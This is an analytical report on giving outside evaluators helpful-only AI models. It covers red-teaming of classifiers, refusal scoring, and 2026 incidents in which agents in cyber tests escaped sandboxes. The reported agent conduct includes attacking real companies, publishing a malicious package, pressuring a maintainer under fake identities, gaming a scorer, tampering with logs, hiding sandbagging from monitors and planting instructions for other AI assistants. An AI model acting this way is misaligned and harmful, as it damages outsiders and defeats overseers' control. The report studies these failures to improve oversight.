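Anthropic's system outdid hundreds of outsiders in two days, but this doesn't show that lending one of them a helpful-only attacker is unnecessary. The published figures compare the system only with the best single entry on each question. Anthropic says the system's findings were also more substantial in total, though this is its own judgment on a test it designed. Both the bounties and the comparison concerned biological weapons, so the result can't be assumed to hold for cyberattacks or for the refusals trained into the model itself.

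The result may strengthen the case for lending outsiders a better attacker. Anthropic's roadmap doesn't say whether the Claude model in the system was helpful-only. But if a strong automated attacker accounts for most of the system's advantage over people, outsiders without one are at a growing disadvantage. Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human testers will become less successful as models overtake them in general ability. An independent evaluator with an attacker of similar strength might find flaws that Anthropic's system missed, because separate groups would probably try different approaches.

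Outsiders have found such flaws before. The American and British government institutes found a range of vulnerabilities in Anthropic's classifiers, some after the classifiers were in use. UK AISI later developed an automated attack that defeated the same family of classifiers. Human attackers had completely succeeded against them only once in more than 3,700 hours of attempts. If Anvil had existed during the work with the institutes, it might have caught some of those problems first, but nobody outside Anthropic can check.

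A developer could share the benefits of a system like Anvil without handing over the attacker. It could let evaluators choose the goals, run the system on its own computers and give the evaluators the full transcripts. They could then see whether the attacker had made serious attempts and ask for more on subjects with few results. They would still depend on the developer to run the strongest version and to pass on everything it found. They could check this by including a few goals with known answers.

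### If open-weight models already comply

Substitutes also weaken the argument for withholding helpful-only models. If a criminal can download a model that answers the same questions, they gain less by stealing a login to a helpful-only one.

Scale AI's *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) provides some evidence of the help attackers can already get from other models. It reports a September 2026 test of six models on 1,849 human-written prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. A judge counted an answer as a violation if it served an attack and was specific enough to act on. The most permissive model, an open-weight release, gave violating answers to 44% of prompts. All the closed frontier models stayed below 16%, and the two lowest were below 1%. Apparently nobody had unlocked the open-weight model before the test, and doing so would probably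 have raised its rate.

Oathout and colleagues argue that when a frontier model refuses an ordinary security question, an attacker moves to a more permissive model. The same reasoning applies to withholding a helpful-only model from evaluators. In the earlier inequality, pD > qL, L should include only the harm a thief could do with the stolen model beyond what they could already do with one they downloaded.

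How much this reduces L depends on the quality of the answers. Scale AI's test measured how often a model gave usable help with an attack, but the published rates don't show how much better a frontier model's help would have been. Explaining a known weakness in a bank's software and discovering a new one could both count as violations. If only the helpful-only frontier model can discover new weaknesses, withholding it still protects people, even if the open-weight model answers readily.

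The more a helpful-only frontier model outperforms open-weight models, the more valuable and dangerous access to it becomes. This creates a difficulty for both sides. People who argue that open-weight attackers are too weak for serious testing are also suggesting that a helpful-only frontier model would give a criminal something new. If they instead argue that withholding the model achieves nothing because open-weight models are nearly as good, they are suggesting that evaluators can use those.

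One of the two arguments could hold without the other if the skills that make a good attacker differed from those that make a dangerous model. Panfilov and colleagues found some evidence that these skills differ. Success as an attacker was most closely related to scores in the social sciences, including psychology, and less closely to scores in science and engineering. The researchers suggest that good attackers may rely on persuasion and an understanding of how people think.

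If an attacker's skill depends more on psychology and persuasion than on technical knowledge, it might keep most of that skill with its biology and cybersecurity classifiers switched on. The evidence for this dependence is only a correlation, and models that do well in psychology tend to do well in chemistry too, so it is hard to tell which ability matters. An attacker chosen for its persuasiveness could also be very useful to a fraudster, so the developer would still need to control who used it.

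## What refusals hide when the model itself is tested

Refusals by an attacking model waste attempts, but when the model being tested refuses, the tester can't tell whether it is capable of the task. A model that knows exactly how to make a toxin and one that knows nothing about it can both reply that they can't help.

### Two ways to score a refusal

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions, refuses 40 and gets 45 of the other 60 right. If the tester counts refusals as wrong answers, the model scores 45%. If the tester leaves them out, it scores 75%. Neither figure is a reliable measure of ability, because the model might know the answers to all 40 refused questions or to none of them. If it refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the rest right, its score without refusals could lie anywhere from

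(1 − r)a to (1 − r)a + r.

In the example, the range is 45% to 85%. It is as wide as the refusal rate, so a tester can't narrow it by repeating questions that the model keeps refusing.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio reports scores both with refusals excluded and with refusals counted as zero. On its test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. By the formula, Opus 4's score on the whole test is uncertain by more than 90 percentage points.

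SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for about a week in April 2026. OpenAI had turned off the biology filters but left the refusal training in place, so this was a safeguards-off model rather than a helpful-only one. GPT-5.5 refused less than 5% of questions on each knowledge test, but it refused practical tasks much more often. It partly or completely refused 23% of the time when asked to design DNA that would evade the checks companies run before making DNA to order. It refused so many steps of a protein-design task that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest. Two of the three experts who questioned the model by hand struggled to establish how much it knew about their specialities.

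GPT-5.5 often refused but then submitted a partly correct answer. On one planning task, it refused in every run but sometimes offered an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. A high refusal rate can therefore hide a dangerous ability and also make the model look safer than it is.

### What experts found in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a test in which seven biology experts used a helpful-only version of ChatGPT Agent, one that didn't refuse. ChatGPT Agent can browse the web and run code as well as answer questions. Each expert spent three to five hours trying potentially dangerous biological tasks with the helpful-only version, then rated it in a survey.

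The experts rated the model's success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It answered questions roughly as well as a specialist but was less reliable when it had to use tools. The experts thought it could substantially help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills, and some of the model's mistakes could make even a semi-experienced person lose months of work and thousands of dollars.

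These are the opinions of seven people, not measurements of what anyone achieved with the model's help. OpenAI did run a controlled study, but with the product's safeguards on. People without a biology background took quizzes about producing two biological agents, with and without ChatGPT Agent. Average scores were 44.7% without it and 50.5% with it on one quiz, and 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it on the other. OpenAI concluded that the product did not have a large effect, but the study was designed to detect only large effects.

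That result is some reassurance about the product, but it can't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or withheld it. If the model withheld it, the reassurance lasts only until somebody gets past the safeguards. A third group using the helpful-only version would have distinguished between the two explanations, but OpenAI would then have had to give dangerous instructions to dozens of contractors.

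### GPT-5 with and without refusals

OpenAI also invited experts to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only GPT-5, but its system card gives no separate scores from them. The clearest comparison in the card comes from SecureBio, which tested both the refusal-trained and helpful-only versions of GPT-5. The scores below are out of 100, as OpenAI reports them.

| Test | With refusal training | Helpful-only |
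|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | Refused every prompt | 97.5 |
| The same task while evading screening | Refused every prompt | 57.9 |
| Programming a laboratory robot | Refused every prompt | 15 |
| Designing a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) for virology | Refused every prompt | 82.5 |
| Virology questions | 41.4 | 37.7 |
| Human pathogen questions | 53.7 | 42.9 |
| Molecular biology questions | 48.0 | 48.2 |
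| Rare specialist knowledge | 47.6 | 46.6 |

In the first four rows, the refusal-trained model looks equally incapable of every task, but the helpful-only model was nearly perfect at one and poor at another, on which experienced humans scored 22. A developer needs to know this difference to decide which abilities to guard most closely. In the last four rows, refusals were rare or absent, so testers lost little by using the refusal-trained model.

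The cybersecurity results are harder to interpret. Pattern Labs, a security firm, tested GPT-5 on 36 hacking challenges, and the model solved 17 of the 18 easy ones, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. OpenAI says that groups testing cybersecurity used models both with and without mitigations, but the system card gives only one set of scores and doesn't specify which version produced them, so readers can't rule out that refusals contributed to some failures.

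### Comparisons from 2026

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a more recent example of the same gap. SecureBio tested the version OpenAI planned to launch and a "railfree" (helpful-only) version. The launch version refused outright to design DNA that would get past screening, while the railfree version set a new high score on the task. In the large majority of attempts, the railfree version found a known method that defeats one commercial screening program, though SecureBio considers the method inconvenient for a criminal to use.

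After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio tested the model's safeguards with a separate set of prompts. The model refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Those prompts were not the screening task, so the 66% doesn't show how easily a user could get help with that task. But it is a reason not to treat a refusal in one test as proof that users can't get the model to help.

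A model that refuses a dangerous task may or may not be able to do it well. On Anthropic's influence-campaign test, the fully trained Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both refused, so a tester with only the public versions would have recorded the same result for both. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored close to the maximum, while the helpful-only Opus 5 fell far short of it.

Anthropic says that outside evaluators test its models with harmlessness training, without it, or in both versions. It also judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers in chemistry and biology. Outsiders could not easily check that judgment by testing Fable 5, the public version, because its filters block the relevant requests.

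### Testing one layer at a time

A target that always complies also lets testers measure a classifier by itself. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of attacks and the model refuses 95% of those. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 get past the classifier, the model refuses 19 of them, and the tester sees one success. With a helpful-only target, the tester sees all 20.

If m is the classifier's miss rate and r is the model's refusal rate, the expected number of successes in N attempts is

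N × m × (1 − r).

This formula is accurate only if the two defences fail independently, meaning that the model refuses the attacks the classifier misses as often as it refuses any others. But the same disguise may work against both, in which case all 20 attacks could succeed against the finished product.

Seeing 20 successes instead of one makes the estimate much more precise. One success in 1,000 attempts is consistent with a success rate between about 0.003% and 0.6%. Even if the tester knows that the model refuses exactly 95% of attempts, the classifier's miss rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 11%. With 20 successes, the range for the miss rate is 1.2% to 3.1%. The tester would need about 20,000 attempts against the full product to see 20 successes.

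Testers who can see which prompts an input filter flags may be able to measure it even if the model refuses those prompts. But an output filter has nothing harmful to catch unless the model writes something harmful. Charnock and colleagues list estimating how much protection the filters provide as one benefit of helpful-only access.

Jailbreaks are another way to get harmful outputs, as the testing of GPT-5 shows. OpenAI reports that people on the security firm Gray Swan's testing platform made 28,367 attempts to get bioweapons information and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreaks. OpenAI checked 60 examples, ten from each of six groups, and found that its output monitor would have blocked 58. The other two were grading errors.

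Even if those 58 examples were a random sample, catching all of them would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 5%. A helpful-only model could have supplied thousands of harmful answers for a more precise test. But in practice the monitor has to catch jailbroken answers, which can look different from freely given ones, so a thorough test would include both.

Without a joint test, we don't know how often ChatGPT Agent and its monitor both fail on the same prompt. On difficult biological prompts, ChatGPT Agent gave a safe response 87.9% of the time without help from its monitor. On another difficult set, the monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous material. Multiplying the two failure rates gives about 2%, but the product's real failure rate on either set could be higher or lower, because OpenAI used different examples for the two tests and deliberately included attacks that an earlier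 monitor had missed.

AISI's testers found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's refusals without making its answers worse. OpenAI's monitor flagged the resulting content in most cases, so the defences usually didn't fail together, but one attack got past all of them. OpenAI was patching it when it published the system card, and said that developing such an attack would in practice have triggered enough warnings to get the user banned.

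### Government tests of Anthropic's classifiers

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested several generations of Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around Anthropic's models, including those on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before the models were released. Anthropic describes three kinds of weakness. Misleading text could cause early classifiers to let harmful exchanges through. Testers could also disguise harmful requests and answers so that the classifiers didn't detect them. Some attacks worked across many requests, including one that the testers' automated system developed from a weaker attack.

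Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of disguised text. One of the universal jailbreaks led it to restructure its safeguards, and fixing that attack alone would have left related ones open. Anthropic gives no success rates, so its account shows that the classifiers had flaws but not how often an ordinary attacker would have found them.

When testers disguise requests to get past a classifier, it helps to have both an unprotected model and the finished product. A disguise can be so heavy that the classifier misses the request but the model can't understand it. Testers can check for this by trying the disguised request on the unprotected model first.

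AISI also had helpful-only variants for its work with OpenAI. Over four rounds of testing and patching, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing the product. AISI's greater access may explain some of the difference, but AISI also had inside information about the monitor and worked over several rounds, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the helpful-only models helped.

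### Whether the scores describe the real model

One objection is that the public never uses a helpful-only model, so a high score on it doesn't mean that customers can get the same help, and a headline about the score could mislead readers. Evaluators can address this by publishing results for both the helpful-only model and the public one, as SecureBio did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The helpful-only score estimates the harm if the safeguards fail, and separate tests estimate how likely that failure is.

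The objection is stronger for tests of how a model tends to behave. Apollo Research tested GPT-5 in situations designed to elicit deception. According to OpenAI, the refusal-trained version acted deceptively in about 4% of runs and the helpful-only version in 28%. An evaluator who tested just the helpful-only version would have greatly overestimated how often the product deceives people in those situations. Evaluators who study honesty or sabotage should usually test the version that people will use.

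Training a model not to refuse may also change its abilities. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-5, the helpful-only version scored almost 11 points lower than the ordinary one on the human pathogen questions. For the older o3, the gap on the same test was about 12 points. Since refusals were rare or absent, they can't explain much of either gap. The two GPT-5 versions were dated 13 days apart in July 2025, so other training changes may have contributed. But the gaps are large enough that a helpful-only score should not count as the upper limit of what a model can do.

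Testers can reduce this problem by giving both versions the tests that neither refuses. If the helpful-only version does worse, its scores on the tasks that the launch version refuses are probably too low as well. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio reported knowledge scores from the launch version and used the railfree version for the task that the launch version refused, which limits the effect of any ability the railfree version lost.

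Helpful-only training doesn't necessarily stop a model from underperforming on purpose. In tests that pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could underperform deliberately without being detected. A low score from a helpful-only model is better evidence of inability than a refusal is, but it isn't proof.

Skilled testers may not need a helpful-only model if they can break the refusals themselves. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5 left its abilities intact, so an evaluator could have used those jailbreaks to measure what the model knew. But AISI had unusual access and expertise. SecureBio's experts had a week with GPT-5.5 and found that innocent-sounding requests could weaken some refusals, but they still couldn't determine the limits of the model's knowledge. Without a helpful-only model, evaluators with little time may not get a result at all.

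### Reviewing the developer's own tests

A developer could keep the helpful-only model, run the worst-case tests itself and let outsiders check the work, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. That review took several weeks, and the assessors saw records of OpenAI's test runs and details of its training method. OpenAI hopes to use such reviews again when outsiders can't practically run the tests.

OpenAI chose a review because few outsiders could have repeated its training runs. That reason is much weaker for a helpful-only model the developer has already trained, since an evaluator only has to send it questions. Anyone with enough resources could also check OpenAI's conclusions by downloading gpt-oss after its release. Outsiders can't download a closed model, so a review of closed-model tests requires more trust in the developer.

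Such a review would be more convincing if the assessors could submit their own questions and choose which transcripts to read. The developer could then keep the model on its own computers and still face questions it hadn't prepared for, though the assessors couldn't immediately follow up on a surprising answer.

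## What has gone wrong when evaluators ran models without safeguards

In 2026, several AI agents attacked real companies and people during tests. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a command line, and work through a long task without a person approving each step. The testers, who included developers and a government institute, wanted to know how well the agents could hack, so they had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests.

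The models in these incidents lacked cyber safeguards, but they were not necessarily helpful-only. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's models still had their safety training and were not the helpful-only versions it sometimes tests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* mentions only that the institute had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. OpenAI's models may have been closer to helpful-only, at least for hacking. OpenAI (2026) first described them as having "reduced cyber refusals", and its later technical report notes that research models often run without production safeguards, including some of the safety training.

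Most of the known cases are containment failures, in which an agent acted on systems outside the test. An unauthorised person can also gain access to the model, or an authorised evaluator can deliberately misuse it. These failures need different precautions. Isolating the test network helps contain an agent, protecting passwords helps keep out unauthorised users, and vetting staff reduces the risk of deliberate misuse.

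### Anthropic's tests in Irregular's environment

Anthropic measures hacking ability partly with capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The security firm Irregular built the environment for some of these exercises. Anthropic told the agent in its prompts that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts did not limit where the agent could look for the flag.

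In one exercise, the fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag in the expected place, came across the real company's website and attacked that instead. It did this in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it also collected users' chat histories and deleted an account.

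Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its exercise with instructions for staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and it spent hundreds of steps looking for a phone number and money to pay for one before it found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database.

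The other two incidents began when an agent lost access to its target. In the first, an internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model then scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into a company's application. In the second, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, then broke into an outsider's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's private information.

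Nobody noticed these incidents at the time. Anthropic began looking for them on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It reviewed 141,006 runs and had found three of the incidents by July 24, though the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

That review missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 incident in August while collecting material for METR, and disclosed it in September, eight months after it happened. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other cases of similar severity.

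The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Spot checks can easily miss events this rare. A tester who reads a random 1% of the transcripts has about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six, and a tester who reads 10% has about a 47% chance. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the runs were over.

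Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had also exploited a weakness in an outside system, after Irregular accidentally left internet access open. The model made several changes inside the other organisation's environment, according to Cyber Daily. Irregular said that the cause was the one Anthropic had already disclosed and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox, the sealed computing environment in which testers run agents. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta with questions about its safeguards, including how the company decides to let testers reduce them.

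When several developers share an evaluator, one mistake by that evaluator can expose all of them. If outsiders get more access, a few specialist firms will probably do much of the testing, so their test environments will need to be vetted at least as carefully as their staff.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and has since resumed them under new rules. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following practices:

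- keep the sandbox off the internet by default, and confirm this before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape from the sandbox, under close supervision, before the real test begins;
- check that the task can be solved;
- write the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment;
- monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the agent goes out of bounds.

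For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the sandbox before the agent can carry them out, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike a product's classifiers, it doesn't have to block hacking in general, so a tester could use a similar monitor with a helpful-only model and still measure what the model can do inside the sandbox.

### UK AISI's tests with the internet switched on

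Unlike Anthropic, AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, partly so that they could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. In late July 2026, it was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them, in 122 runs altogether. AISI counted 19 actions, across ten runs, that agents took on the live internet and that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

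These figures imply that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) went out of bounds, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). An evaluator who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol might have concluded that open internet access was a tolerable risk. AISI had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code for approval and created fake identities to pressure one of them. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also planted instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants into running harmful code. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and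 reused its accounts.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledges that some actions had limited effects and that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided.

The unauthorised activity started on July 25. AISI's security staff noticed it on July 28, when they saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had built a monitor for the evaluation itself. If the agent hadn't used Tor, the runs might have continued for longer.

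Some of the prompts also contained a mistake that led agents to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. This may have pushed them towards more extreme methods, but it doesn't fully explain their behavior, since agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions.

On October 1, UK AISI published an update on the security of its test environment and the work still to be done. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. For its follow-up experiments, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI had another model invent the results of every command the agent gave, so that none of the agent's actions reached a real system. Evaluators can use this method to study whether an agent would attack,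 but it is less useful for measuring whether the attack would work.

### OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face

The most extensive known attack began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its own models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent carried out most of the attack, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents had no direct internet access and could install software only through Artifactory, a store of packages that OpenAI hosted on its own network.

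No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck began using Artifactory to leave messages for one another. On July 8, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, might hold material related to their tasks. They broke in using credentials they found in public places and flaws they discovered. According to OpenAI, by July 13 they had run commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its computers.

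Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI thought the agents were looking for solutions to steal, but the researchers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

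OpenAI had several warnings. A team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access around May 26. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using Artifactory to move around the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, as Axios also reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents overloaded Artifactory and it went down. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The company blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

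Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible, and it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible on July 20, when it found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had saved, following another security alert.

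OpenAI stopped the evaluation, removed Artifactory from the test environment and shut down the research model. It has since been building stronger sandboxes, monitoring the models' reasoning and creating the offline environments it described in October. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that these measures came too late to prevent another escape in September, after which OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months.

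The breach also raises doubts about relying on logs. Agents found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and Wijk and colleagues found small instances of this in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering it saw changed the logs its own monitors receive. Vetted access would require keeping the record somewhere the agent can't write to, because a transcript from inside the sandbox may not be reliable.

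### Leaked access to Mythos

In spring 2026, a group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, traces the leak to a worker at an Anthropic contractor who already had some access to Anthropic's services. A recent breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI, had exposed how Anthropic named its earlier models, which helped the group guess where to find Mythos online. The worker then let colleagues use it.

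The group reportedly asked Mythos only for simple things, such as building websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice and cut them off. There is no report that they used it to attack anyone. To catch them, Anthropic would probably have had to notice that the wrong people were using the model, because the group wasn't making dangerous requests that it could look for.

This case resembles the risk of lending out a helpful-only model more closely than the containment failures do. Anthropic kept Mythos on its own servers, as most proposals for vetted access would require, but outsiders still reached it through a trusted company. Mythos still had its refusal training, so the same access to a helpful-only model could have been more dangerous.

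A developer could reduce this risk by tying each account to a named person and a particular model, so that someone with access to one service can't find another by guessing its address. It could also keep the helpful-only version off any network that contractors use for other work. Both measures would be easier to apply to a few evaluators than to all the companies that use Mythos for ordinary business.

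### Deliberate misuse by an evaluator

None of the incident reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI describes an evaluator who deliberately used a model to do harm. The Mythos case comes closest, because the worker appears to have knowingly exceeded their permission. But Tom's Hardware identifies the person as a contractor's employee rather than an evaluator, and the group apparently did nothing harmful with the model.

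No evaluator is known to have misused a model without safeguards, but this is weak evidence that evaluators are trustworthy, because a dishonest evaluator's requests can look like ordinary test questions in a log. Anthropic's large searches wouldn't have found such misuse either, since they looked for agents that had reached the internet.

Few outsiders have had helpful-only access, so there have been few chances for misuse. Suppose ten organisations had each used such a model for two years without misusing it. By the same calculation as for failed attacks, 20 organisation-years with no cases give a 95% upper bound of about 14% a year for each organisation. The true rate is probably far lower, but a clean record of that size couldn't show it, even if it were certain that no misuse had gone unnoticed.

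### Whether developers are safer than outsiders

The 2026 containment failures don't give much support to the assumption that developers can contain helpful-only models better than evaluators can. People who want to keep these models with developers rely on that assumption.

| Case | Who ran the agents | How they reached the internet | When the tester found out | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
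| Anthropic's four incidents | Anthropic, in an environment built by Irregular | Somebody left it open by mistake | About three months after the earliest of the first three, and seven months after the fourth | Entry to real systems, data taken, an account deleted |
| AISI | AISI | AISI allowed it | Within about three days | None found |
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | Agents exploited an unknown flaw | 12 days after agents got out in July | Wide access to Hugging Face's systems and some private data |

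AISI, the only outside evaluator that ran the agents itself, found its problem fastest and reported the least harm. It was also partly lucky, because it had not blocked the agents' internet access and depended on a stranger to reject the malicious code. OpenAI's sandbox was much harder to escape, but its agents did far more damage once they got out, and its staff let the evaluation continue after a warning.

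Accident rates from these cases are a poor basis for ranking the organisations. AISI's figure of 8% of runs covers every action outside the test's limits, while Anthropic's 0.004% covers only runs in which an agent got into somebody else's system. Anthropic's total number of runs also included many that were probably less demanding. Developers run far more tests than outsiders do, and they usually start earlier, when a model has had less safety training.

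Most of the evidence also comes from the organisations that had the accidents. Anthropic found its incidents only because it looked for them, so an organisation that hasn't reported any may not have looked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That excluded most of the warnings and all of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say they disclosed anything else it removed that was important to their conclusions.

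In an October 2 article, Gioino reports a warning from Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, that developers run new models internally before much safety testing, in some cases with their cyber safeguards off. Chan thought this was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents" but didn't name one. If he is right, refusing outsiders access to a model doesn't prevent its risky use, because the developer's own staff and automated systems may already be running it with few safeguards.

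The cases suggest that who controls the agent's tools matters more than who owns the model. Anthropic had possession of its models throughout the Irregular incidents, but the agents were acting in another company's environment, and each company could assume that the other had checked the network. The same weakness would exist if a developer hosted the model and an evaluator supplied the sandbox, unless one of them was clearly responsible for testing the sandbox's boundary.

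### Whether the models' own restraint stopped an attack

A helpful-only model may lack some of the restraint that safety training gives other models. If that restraint prevented much of the potential harm in 2026, running helpful-only agents in the same conditions would be considerably more dangerous.

A model's own restraint ended at most one of Anthropic's incidents. The internal research model had been breaking into neighbouring systems for several hundred steps when it recognised the name of a real company, wrote that the company was out of bounds and ended the attack. In July, Anthropic presented this as a hopeful sign, because the model was the newest of the three and the only one that had stopped. For its September assessment, Anthropic replayed that moment many times, and the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of the replays.

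Even so, the model might have stopped eventually in most cases. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten steps, the chance that it was still attacking would halve about every 120 steps. But if the same reasoning kept leading it to continue, it might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Of the other attacks, Opus 4.7's ended when the company's system stopped responding, and Mythos 5's ended when it ran out of time while preparing a second malicious package. The early Opus 4.6 used up its allowance of text. It had tried to quit the exercise eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the quit command from working. A working exit might have prevented that incident. When Anthropic gave the research model a permitted way to quit and replayed the moment it lost its target, the model quit every time.

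At Hugging Face, many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. A discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Its refusal made no practical difference because hundreds of others were still involved.

The follow-up experiments suggest that these models responded better to instructions than to signs that they were hurting someone. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the AISI incident with up to 16 added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued its attack in every replay with all 16 facts, even though it usually acknowledged that a real person would be harmed when asked. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

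Anthropic saw a similar pattern with Opus 4.7. Evidence that the target was a long-established business made no difference, but a note from the operator prohibiting access stopped the attack completely. The effect can also fade within a few steps. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the task's limits immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when there were three steps in between. In one clear exception to the pattern, a line explicitly stating that a server was on the public internet always stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one.

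A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions, so it may keep much of the restraint that comes from a clear rule in the prompt but lose more of the restraint that comes from concern for other people. Mythos 5 showed little of that concern during the attacks, so its loss might be small. The loss could be larger for newer models.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises, with the models' cyber classifiers off. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model did not try, they recorded the main explanation in its reasoning.

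| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
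| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 seems to have held back mainly because it found no way to succeed, while Opus 5.5 gave reasons that a helpful-only version might not share. Opus 5.5's score is also hard to interpret because the newer Anthropic models often suspected that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, and they might act differently without that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more readily than it would have on a real network, because it concluded in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were made up.

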